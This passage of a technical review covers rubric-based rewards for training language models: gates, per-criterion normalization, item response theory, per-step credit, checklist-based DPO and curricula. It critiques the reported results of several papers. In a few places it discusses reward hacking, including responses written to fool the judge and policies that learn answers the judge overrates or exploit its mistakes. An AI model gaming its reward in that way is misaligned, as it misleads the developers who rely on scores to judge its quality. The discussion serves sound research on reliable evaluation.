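The gate gives the incomplete answer and the wrong one the same reward, which removes some of the levels that made the reward dense. If every answer in the group fails an essential criterion, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Like a bundled criterion, a gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict on an essential criterion can reduce an answer's reward to zero.

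### One overall score

A judge can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating, instead of giving separate verdicts to be added up. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and tried it alongside the weighted sum. It lets the judge consider how the criteria interact. For example, the judge can refuse credit for naming limewater if the answer then says the limewater turns red.

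An overall 1-to-10 rating has at most ten levels, doesn't show which criterion caused a low score, and leaves the judge free to ignore the weights. Even so, training on an overall rating did as well as ProRubric in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Weng and colleagues use an overall rating as a supplement, from a judge that doesn't read the rubric. Their reward has up to three parts, each between 0 and 1: a weighted rubric score with half credit for partly satisfied criteria, the overall rating, and the share of checks passed in code for things like length and required words. They tested the parts on RewardBench v2, which measures how well a reward picks the better answer, and in training a 7-billion-parameter model. WritingBench measures the quality of the trained model's writing:

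| Reward | RewardBench v2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code checks | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall rating to the rubric raised the RewardBench score by 7.7 points but raised the trained model's scores by only 1.0 and 0.5, about as much as they varied between repeated evaluations. One possible reason is that Weng and colleagues gradually reduce the rating's influence to zero during training, because they think it is most useful while answers still differ greatly in quality. Code checks barely changed the RewardBench score but added 3.5 points on IFEval, which consists of instructions that code can check.

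### Normalizing each criterion separately

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with separate normalization of each criterion. Huawei published the method in May, and it trains models that answer questions about images. Its rubrics have about three criteria per question, and code can check roughly 61% of the criteria.

For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a line of text, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extractor can't see the correct value, which prevents copying. For the other criteria, a judge model reads a reference text and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Neither model sees the image, because a model that could work out the answer from the image might credit a response that never states it.

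Some of the programs give scores on a continuous scale. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9 for similarity to the correct text, so the difference almost vanishes in the total. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up:

$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the original score of one answer, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest in the group. The limits $\ell$ and $u$ depend on a threshold for acceptable work. If all the scores are above it, the new scores run from 0.5 to 1. If all are below it, the new scores run from 0 to 0.5, so that the best of several bad answers doesn't get full credit. If some are above and some below, the new scores run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, transcriptions that score 0.90,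 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00.

The gate then sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but below 1. A separate check also sets the reward to zero for answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

Together, the two steps can leave a nearly perfect answer with no reward. Suppose a question has two essential transcription criteria, and an answer scores 0.96 on both in a group where scores range from 0.90 to 0.99. Both scores become 0.83, which counts as partial success on two essential criteria, so the answer gets no reward. Like GRPO's rescaling, the stretching also treats trivial gaps the same as meaningful ones.

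Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on three sets of questions. They compared their method with ordinary training on verifiable rewards. These are average scores over fifteen benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 73.5:

| Training questions | Ordinary verifiable rewards | Robust Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
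| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The method has the higher average every time, though with the DeepVision questions it leads on only nine of the fifteen benchmarks. The researchers reported each run's saved model with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the scores for all the trained models are probably somewhat too high. The main comparison also changes everything at once, so it doesn't show whether the separate normalization helped or whether the gate did.

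They do isolate the effect of hiding information from the judge. They wrote 1,000 faulty responses of four kinds and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit, in percent:

| Setup | Accuracy on normal answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
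| Nothing hidden from the judge | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking by program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Without the program, accuracy on normal answers is slightly higher, but faulty responses get undeserved credit more often in every category. A developer who measured only accuracy on normal answers would have picked the setup without the program. The correct verdicts came from a vote among frontier models, so the figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

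### Treating criteria like exam questions

A weighted sum gives two answers the same score if they earn the same number of points, even if one satisfied harder criteria. Exam designers can tell such cases apart with item response theory. It estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, accounting for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

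A Chinese news report, 科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026), describes a method called Rubric Response Theory that applies this to rubrics. Each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. In the standard form of such a model, an answer of quality $\theta$ satisfies the criterion with probability

$$\Phi\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method starts from the assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero, and takes as the reward the most probable value of $\theta$ given the verdicts. A small neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the training program updates the network as the policy improves.

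科技行者 gives an example in which two answers each have a weighted score of 0.80 on a rubric of five criteria. One fails only the hardest criterion and gets an estimated quality of +1.00. The other fails only the easiest and gets +1.61.

This ordering isn't guaranteed, however. Under the formula above, a verdict counts for more the further the criterion's difficulty is from the answer's quality, in either direction. Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, both have a discrimination of 1, and quality has a variance of 1. An answer that satisfies only the harder criterion is rated about +0.6, and one that satisfies only the easier criterion about +0.4. With difficulties of −2 and 0, the order reverses. Satisfying only the harder criterion now gives about −0.6, and satisfying only the easier one about −0.4, because failing such an easy criterion is strong evidence of a poor answer.

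The choice of curve also affects the ranking. With the logistic curve, which is more common in machine learning, the ranking again depends only on a weighted sum, in which each satisfied criterion adds its discrimination. The difficulty of the criteria has no effect on the ranking.

A more basic objection is that an exam measures a student's ability, whereas a reward has to reflect the quality of a single answer. A strong student's failure on an easy question may just be a slip. But if the easiest criterion is to send a patient to the hospital, an answer that omits this is bad, however many difficult criteria it satisfies. A criterion's difficulty therefore can't replace a weight for its importance.

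The theory may be more useful for deciding which criteria to check. A criterion gives the most information about answers whose quality equals its difficulty, half of which pass. This matches the conclusion from $p(1-p)$ and suggests saving money by having the judge check only the few most informative criteria for each group and skip those whose verdicts are almost certain.

### Spreading credit over the steps of a task

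AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in nine simulated apps by writing code, often over fifteen or twenty turns. An agent can finish a task despite several useless steps, or fail because of a single bad one. GRPO would still give every step of an attempt the same advantage.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use the judge's verdicts to divide the advantage among the steps. Their method, developed at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University, works as follows:

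1. The policy attempts the same task six times.
2. The judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the task description and adds more after reading each attempt. It merges them into one list, with instructions to keep them mutually exclusive so that no mistake counts twice.
3. For each attempt, the judge marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible.
4. The training program drops the criteria that no attempt failed. The reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by the number of applicable criteria.
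5. GRPO converts the rewards into an advantage for each attempt, and the program distributes it over the steps.

The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of the verdicts citing it that are passes. (A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the others.) If the attempt's advantage $A$ is positive or zero, the step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, and if $A$ is negative, it is $1 - Q_j$. Every token in the step then gets the advantage

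$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all the steps together. An invented attempt with three steps shows the effect:

| Step | Tokens | Verdicts citing the step | Advantage if the attempt has +1 | Advantage if the attempt has −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 passes | +2.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 pass, 1 failure | +1.33 | −1.33 |
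| 3 | 200 | 1 failure | 0 | −1.33 |

The total over all 400 tokens is the same as in ordinary GRPO, so the method redistributes credit without adding any. Dividing by the length of the step prevents the agent from increasing a step's influence by making it longer. A bad step in a good attempt gets an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce it. This is better than ordinary GRPO, which would, but training discourages the step only if it also appears in an attempt that did worse than average.

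Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with and without the two main parts of the method. For comparison, they also trained it on AppWorld's own tests of whether the agent had completed the task. AppWorld groups related tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it completes every task in it. The last column is a customer-service benchmark that the model never trained on. All figures are success rates in percent:

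| Training reward | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios | τ-bench Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.4 | 41.1 | 49.7 | 30.2 | 15.8 |
| True success or failure | 80.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 38.3 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, credit per step | 81.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 39.2 | 18.7 |
| New rubrics for each group | 82.1 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 40.6 | 19.7 |
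| DRACO (new rubrics, credit per step) | 85.3 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 40.7 | 20.4 |

Every rubric reward led to better results on normal tasks than training on true success or failure, which provides no training signal when all six attempts in a group have the same result. Credit per step added 3.2 points on normal tasks when the rubrics were new for each group, but only 0.8 with a fixed rubric. Gandhi and colleagues explain that a fixed rubric's general criteria rarely point to particular steps. The evidence is weaker on the challenge tasks, which involve unfamiliar apps. There, the model trained with the plain fixed rubric completed more scenarios than the one trained with DRACO, and adding credit per step to the fixed rubric made the results worse.

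Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Rewards assigned at random also raised the success rate on normal tasks, to 74.0%, so some of DRACO's 15.9-point gain may not come from the content of its rubrics. The paper also doesn't check whether the judge cites the right steps.

In the same experiment, the fixed rubric quickly became too easy. The agents passed about 95% of its criteria after 25 training steps. With new rubrics, the average pass rate was 67% without credit per step and 74% with it. Part of the gap between the fixed and new rubrics is automatic, because the program removes criteria that every attempt passed, but the judge also writes new criteria for the policy's current mistakes.

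### Rewarding a step in the middle of a task

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard reward a single intermediate step. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query, a search engine retrieves passages, and another model answers from them. They train only the rewriter. Each query gets one reward, so credit doesn't have to be divided among steps, and the reward is dense mainly in the sense that it has many levels.

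To write the rubric, the researchers had experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, then condensed the explanations into four criteria. These are preserving the user's intent (35% of the rubric score), keeping important names and numbers (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward blends this rubric score with a measure of how many of the top search results contain the answer and how high they rank, reduced for garbled or unfaithful queries.

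They trained Qwen3-1.7B on general-knowledge questions with several rewards. Recall is the percentage of questions for which one of the top three passages contains the answer. The last column gives the percentage of groups of eight queries in which the rewards differ, measured before training:

| Method | Recall | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9 | n/a |
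| Pass or fail | 68.0 | 6.5 |
| Retrieval score in steps | 68.5 | 17.5 |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9 | 41.4 |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 74.0 | 44.6 |

The abstract's "up to 6%" improvement is relative to a rewriter trained on pass-or-fail rewards, and that rewriter did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The best rewriter gained 2.1 points over the original question.

The two right-hand columns separate two effects of the reward. Nearly all the increase in groups with differing rewards came from grading the retrieval score more finely, but this only brought recall back to its level without rewriting. The rubric added few such groups, yet it raised recall by 2.1 points. More reward levels give GRPO different rewards to compare within a group, and the criteria determine whether the higher-scoring queries are better.

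The paper's figures suggest that most wasted groups came from easy prompts, although its explanation emphasizes difficult ones, on which every query fails. Only 18% of groups failed completely under the pass-or-fail reward, and if 6.5% were mixed, the remaining three-quarters succeeded completely. The method is meant for fields where answers can't be checked automatically, but its retrieval score depends on finding a known correct answer in the passages. In a field without such answers, the rubric would have to supply much more of the reward.

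## Offline and online training with rubric scores

Papers on rubrics use the word "offline" in two senses. An offline rubric is one that the developer finishes before training and doesn't change afterward. Offline training uses answers that a model wrote and a judge scored beforehand. The second sense is the one that matters for training methods. One doesn't imply the other, and Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained online with offline rubrics. They finished every rubric before training began, but their policy kept writing new answers for the judge to score. OnlineRubrics changes both the criteria and the answers during training.

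### Fine-tuning on the best answers

The simplest offline use of a rubric score is as a filter. A developer collects several answers to each prompt, has a judge score them, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes a model to imitate it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (*RubricHub*, 2026) did this on a large scale at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They first built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. They had several strong models draft criteria, then used another prompt to merge the drafts, keeping the higher weight when two criteria meant the same thing. A model then compared two excellent answers and added harder criteria, much as in *Chasing the Tail*. The writing and medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each.

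To make the fine-tuning data, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answer if its rubric score was above 0.6, and otherwise discarded the prompt. This gave them 30,000 examples for training Qwen3 base models, which have had no instruction training. They followed this with online reinforcement learning, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and eight answers per prompt. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model:

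| Training | HealthBench | IFEval | CreateWriting-V3 | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.8 | 49.5 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Filtered answers | 44.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Filtered answers, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 58.5 | 74.4 |

The last two rows don't describe single models, because Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five subjects.

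On HealthBench, filtering raised the score by 21.6 points, and reinforcement learning then added another 24.9. Reinforcement learning alone came within 3.1 points of the combined result. Filtering first added 7 to 9 points over reinforcement learning alone on IFEval, CreateWriting-V3 and Arena-Hard, and almost nothing on GPQA-Diamond. Filtering did better than reinforcement learning on CreateWriting-V3, although Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning beats filtering in every subject.

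Only part of the first gain of 21.6 points comes from filtering with the rubric, because a base model would improve by imitating almost any answers from GPT-5.1. In another experiment, which varied the number of candidates, the trained model scored 43.6 on HealthBench with one answer per prompt and 48.8 with the best of twelve. Choosing by rubric score therefore added about 5 points, and plain imitation probably accounts for most of the rest. The comparison is rough, because the main run had six candidates per prompt and scored only 44.4, which suggests that the two experiments differed in other ways.

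The denominator of the rubric score doesn't matter in GRPO, but it also affects which answers pass a fixed threshold. An answer with 10 of the 12 positive points on the carbon dioxide rubric scores 0.83 and passes. If the writer adds advanced criteria worth 8 points that no candidate satisfies, the same answer scores 0.50, and the filter drops the prompt from the training data. A developer who makes rubrics more exhaustive should lower the threshold or replace it with a rule that keeps a fixed share of the prompts.

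RubricHub comes close to testing the five principles, but not separately. Li and colleagues use a list of thirteen, including coverage, independence, atomicity and verifiability. Online training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without this list gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding the principles and a reference answer raised the score to 63.8, merging drafts from several models raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The first gain, of 2.9 points, is the combined effect of all thirteen principles and the reference answer.

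The training rubrics also resemble the test, HealthBench. Li and colleagues' judge prompt repeats an example about iron supplements from Rezaei and colleagues' prompt, and both prompts seem to derive from HealthBench's grading prompt. The final model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. On GPQA-Diamond, which has no rubric, it scored 58.5, below GPT-5's 85.7. I read the HealthBench result as evidence that the model learned to write the kind of answer that rubrics reward, not that it knows more medicine than GPT-5.

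### Turning scores into preferred and rejected answers

Filtering throws away the worse answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from them as well. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the starting model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The rubric scores only determine which answer is $y^+$, so the loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are.

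Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built such pairs from rubrics, which they call checklists. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and went through these steps:

1. Four small Qwen models answer the instruction, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100.
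2. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers.
3. The 72B model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise. If a program can check the item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
4. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item.
5. In each of these pairs, the answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one.

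Steps 4 and 5 use different measures, which can produce weak examples. Suppose a checklist has two items of equal weight. One answer scores 95 and 20, and the other scores 30 and 86. The pair passes the filter because the answers differ by 65 points on the first item, but their averages are 57.5 and 58. DPO then treats the second answer as clearly better, although its average is only half a point higher. Also requiring a minimum difference in the averages would remove such pairs.

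For comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same model on pairs from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and on pairs from the same 72B judge without a checklist. The FollowBench column gives the share of constraints that answers satisfied:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
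| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source that improved every benchmark. It led on the three benchmarks that test whether an answer follows specific instructions, but Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

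The comparison with one overall score is the most useful, because the judge, the prompts and the 25 repeated scores were the same. Adding the checklist raised the results by 3 to 8 points on all five benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the programs, which the overall score didn't use. The test format may also contribute, since InFoBench, where the checklist's advantage was largest, breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions as the checklists do. The checklist still led by 3.4 points on IFEval, which is scored by programs and so isn't affected by a judge's preferences.

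Viswanathan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the checklists, and had people rate them for some of the same qualities as the five principles. They then trained a model on each kind:

| Measure | Written from the instruction alone | Written after seeing answers of varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity, rated by people | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Comprehensiveness, rated by people | 74.0 | 82.0 |
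| Objectivity, rated by people | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| IFEval after training | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench after training | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench after training | 82.5 | 84.4 |

The checklists that people rated as better produced better models on two of the three benchmarks. The ratings differed most on atomicity, but they don't show that atomicity caused the gain, because the other qualities changed at the same time and the ratings cover only 50 instructions. When GPT-4o rated checklists for all 500 instructions in the benchmark, the atomicity scores were almost the same (98.6 and 99.0), and the second kind scored lower on comprehensiveness.

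Every checklist includes one criterion that breaks the principles. In early experiments, trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which the narrower items did not prevent. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a universal requirement, with the maximum weight of 100, that the answer address the request directly, leave out off-topic material, and match the context in tone. It combines several tests, and at least the last is partly a matter of taste.

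### Online training with rubrics from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B online with two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and each run lasted 300 steps.

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a direct 1-to-10 rating. (The original abstract of July 2025 gave 28%, for a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations.) The 31% and 7% figures come from the variant in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating. Adding up separate verdicts did somewhat worse. The results therefore support showing a judge explicit criteria more than they support summing the verdicts.

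A smaller set of experiments separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
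| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 0.3 points higher than comparison with a reference answer, a difference they describe with the phrase "significantly surpasses". Rubrics written without a reference answer helped about as much as comparison with the reference answer itself. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added another 4 points.

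The physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than the model's, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics. This is surprising because human rubrics had a large advantage in *RubricBench*, but the models there had no reference answers. A good reference answer meets many of the requirements that a prompt leaves unstated, so a model that has one only needs to turn those requirements into criteria.

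Another experiment removed parts of the rubric. Training with all the criteria gave a HealthBench score of 37.2, and keeping only the essential ones lowered it to 34.9. This is the paper's closest test of a single principle, exhaustiveness. The score fell as expected, but HealthBench rewards wide coverage, so a model trained on fewer criteria would tend to score lower on it anyway. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

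Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes other models will make. The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. One rubric concerns a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate, a treatment for acid in the blood, and lists as a pitfall that the answer "does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". An answer that leaves out this warning satisfies the criterion. The weighted-sum variant awards points for satisfying a pitfall, on the assumption that it describes something good, so the formula, applied literally, rewards the omission. The prompt for the rubric writer asked for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so other rubrics probably have the same problem. None of the five principles rules out this wording, but the tip in *Chasing the Tail* that "yes" should always mean a good answer does.

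GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because it has an answer key. The gain there was much smaller, but it shows that the policy learned something besides how to get high scores from one judge.

### Online training with expert rubrics

Mehta and colleagues took the opposite approach to data, with about 900 training prompts and a rubric by a human expert for each. On held-out prompts, training brought their 4-billion-parameter model almost level with an untrained Qwen3 model about sixty times its size (73.4% of criteria satisfied, against 73.9%). In a separate experiment, they trained GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, to work as an agent in the simulated company CoreCraft. This table shows where each model improved, in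 percent:

| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AdvancedIF, single request | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvancedIF, following a system prompt | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MultiChallenge, retaining instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MultiChallenge, remembering the user's details | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| GLM 4.6, CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| GLM 4.6, τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
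| GLM 4.6, Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The small model trained only on single requests, yet it improved most at following instructions over a long conversation. Mehta and colleagues think both tasks depend on keeping track of many requirements at once. The training rubrics have a median of 19 criteria, so the model gets plenty of practice at this.

These tests provide better evidence of transfer than most. GPT-5-mini was the judge in training, while AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge were written by outsiders and use their own judges. Both still grade with rubrics, as the training reward did. τ²-Bench and Toolathlon also have their own grading procedures. The small model's 15.5-point gain on held-out prompts comes from a less independent test, because the same experts wrote the training and held-out rubrics, and Mehta and colleagues don't name the judge used for the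 held-out prompts.

Mehta and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training, but they never train it on the same prompts with a different reward. A direct rating or a model-written rubric might have produced some of the same gains. They also compare their gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF with the 6.7 points another team gained using model-written rubrics, but the two teams started from different models and trained them differently, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. No experiment changes one principle while holding the others fixed.

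### Introducing criteria one at a time

A static rubric gives the policy the same target throughout training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested how long a single criterion remains useful. They trained models to write short stories for 200 steps, rewarding each model on one criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality rose until about step 100 and then fell.

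Their method therefore begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The earlier criteria stay in the reward so that the policy keeps satisfying them.

The scoring is also different. The judge doesn't decide whether a story satisfies a criterion, but which of two stories satisfies it better. For criterion $m$, story $i$ in a group of $G$ receives the share of the other stories that it beats:

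$$R_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}^{(m)}$$

where $y_{i \succ j}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise. With eight stories, this takes 28 comparisons per criterion. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, so the method needs no stronger model.

With pairwise scoring, a criterion keeps distinguishing answers even when they have all become good. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their rewards run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, however good or bad the stories are. The disadvantage, as with GRPO's rescaling, is that if the stories are equally good, the judge's arbitrary preferences produce the same spread of rewards as a real difference in quality.

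The researchers trained models with each combination of the two ideas. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's:

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once, absolute scores | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Whole rubric at once, pairwise | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| One criterion at a time, absolute scores | 55.7 | 61.4 |
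| One criterion at a time, pairwise | 73.9 | 69.3 |

For fiction, most of the gain came from pairwise scoring. Adding criteria gradually did not improve absolute scores and added 4.3 and 1.1 points to pairwise scores. The order of the criteria may matter more than adding them gradually. Three other runs with random orders had win rates of 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 on FictionBench, but 51.4, 62.1 and 72.1 on Creative Writing V3.

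Health advice showed the reverse. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, a fixed list with absolute scores improved on the starting model by 7.5%. Introducing the same kind of criteria one at a time raised the improvement to 23.9%, and pairwise scoring raised it only to 25.4%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily a judge can verify the criteria. A judge can tell fairly clearly whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so an absolute verdict is reliable. Whether a story has a clear plot structure is harder to judge alone than by comparing two stories. If they are right, a developer who has to keep some subjective criteria should have the judge compare answers on those and give absolute verdicts on the rest. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the two subjects differ in many other ways.

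The curriculum also beat training with a separate rubric for each conversation, which reached 10.5%. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a generic list did worse than rubrics for individual prompts, but that list had four broad criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. Motwani and colleagues derived their thirteen criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so their list was fitted to the test in advance.

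The fiction results don't have this problem, and their evaluation is unusually independent of the training. The policy trained against a small Qwen model, while three frontier models from different companies judged the results. Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The other story in each pair came from the starting model, so this comparison doesn't show that the curriculum is better than a static rubric. The frontier judges also preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons, but when Claude Opus 4.5 scored the stories against a rubric, the trained model got 40.0 and the starting model 40.8.

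### How offline and online training respond to a bad criterion

An argument from the appendix of *Rubric Curriculum RL* makes it possible to compare offline and online training directly. Take two answers by the same policy to the same prompt. Let $|\Delta|$ be the difference in their true quality and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. Picking an answer at random gives the average quality of the two. Letting the judge pick adds $|\Delta|(q-\tfrac12)$, so over many pairs the gain is

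$$\text{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac{1}{2})\,\bigr]$$

If the answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of the difference, filtering with two candidates gives a gain of 0.04. Motwani and colleagues show that a small step of online training on pairwise rewards, of size $\eta$, improves the policy by about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\text{Gap}$. Both methods depend on the same quantity, but filtering uses its value for one fixed set of answers, while online training needs it to stay positive for every new version of the policy. It can shrink to zero if the answers become too similar or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It can also turn negative if the policy finds answers that the judge overrates, and from then on each update makes the policy worse.

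A flawed criterion can spread an error further in online training than in offline filtering. Suppose the criterion rewards the false claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, and 1% of candidate answers include that claim. Even if those answers always score highest, a filter that keeps the best of six will select one only about 6% of the time, because the other sets of six won't contain the claim. Online training can exceed that rate because each update can make the claim more common. If each update doubled the odds of the claim, it would appear in about 91% of answers after ten updates.

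In offline training, the developer can also check for bad selections before they affect the model. The selected answers are a fixed set, so someone can read a sample, notice the remark and correct the criterion. If the verdicts are saved, the developer can drop one criterion and add up the points again to see which selections depended on it, without another call to the judge. I'd do this for the criteria with the largest weights before any fine-tuning. A developer can inspect answers during online training too, but the next version of the policy may exploit a different fault.

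Reading the data won't catch every problem. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the models that wrote overviews instead of answers had been trained offline. DPO can amplify a slight tendency in the preferred answers into a behavior that hardly any of them shows, which is difficult to predict from the pairs. Both methods therefore require testing the finished model.

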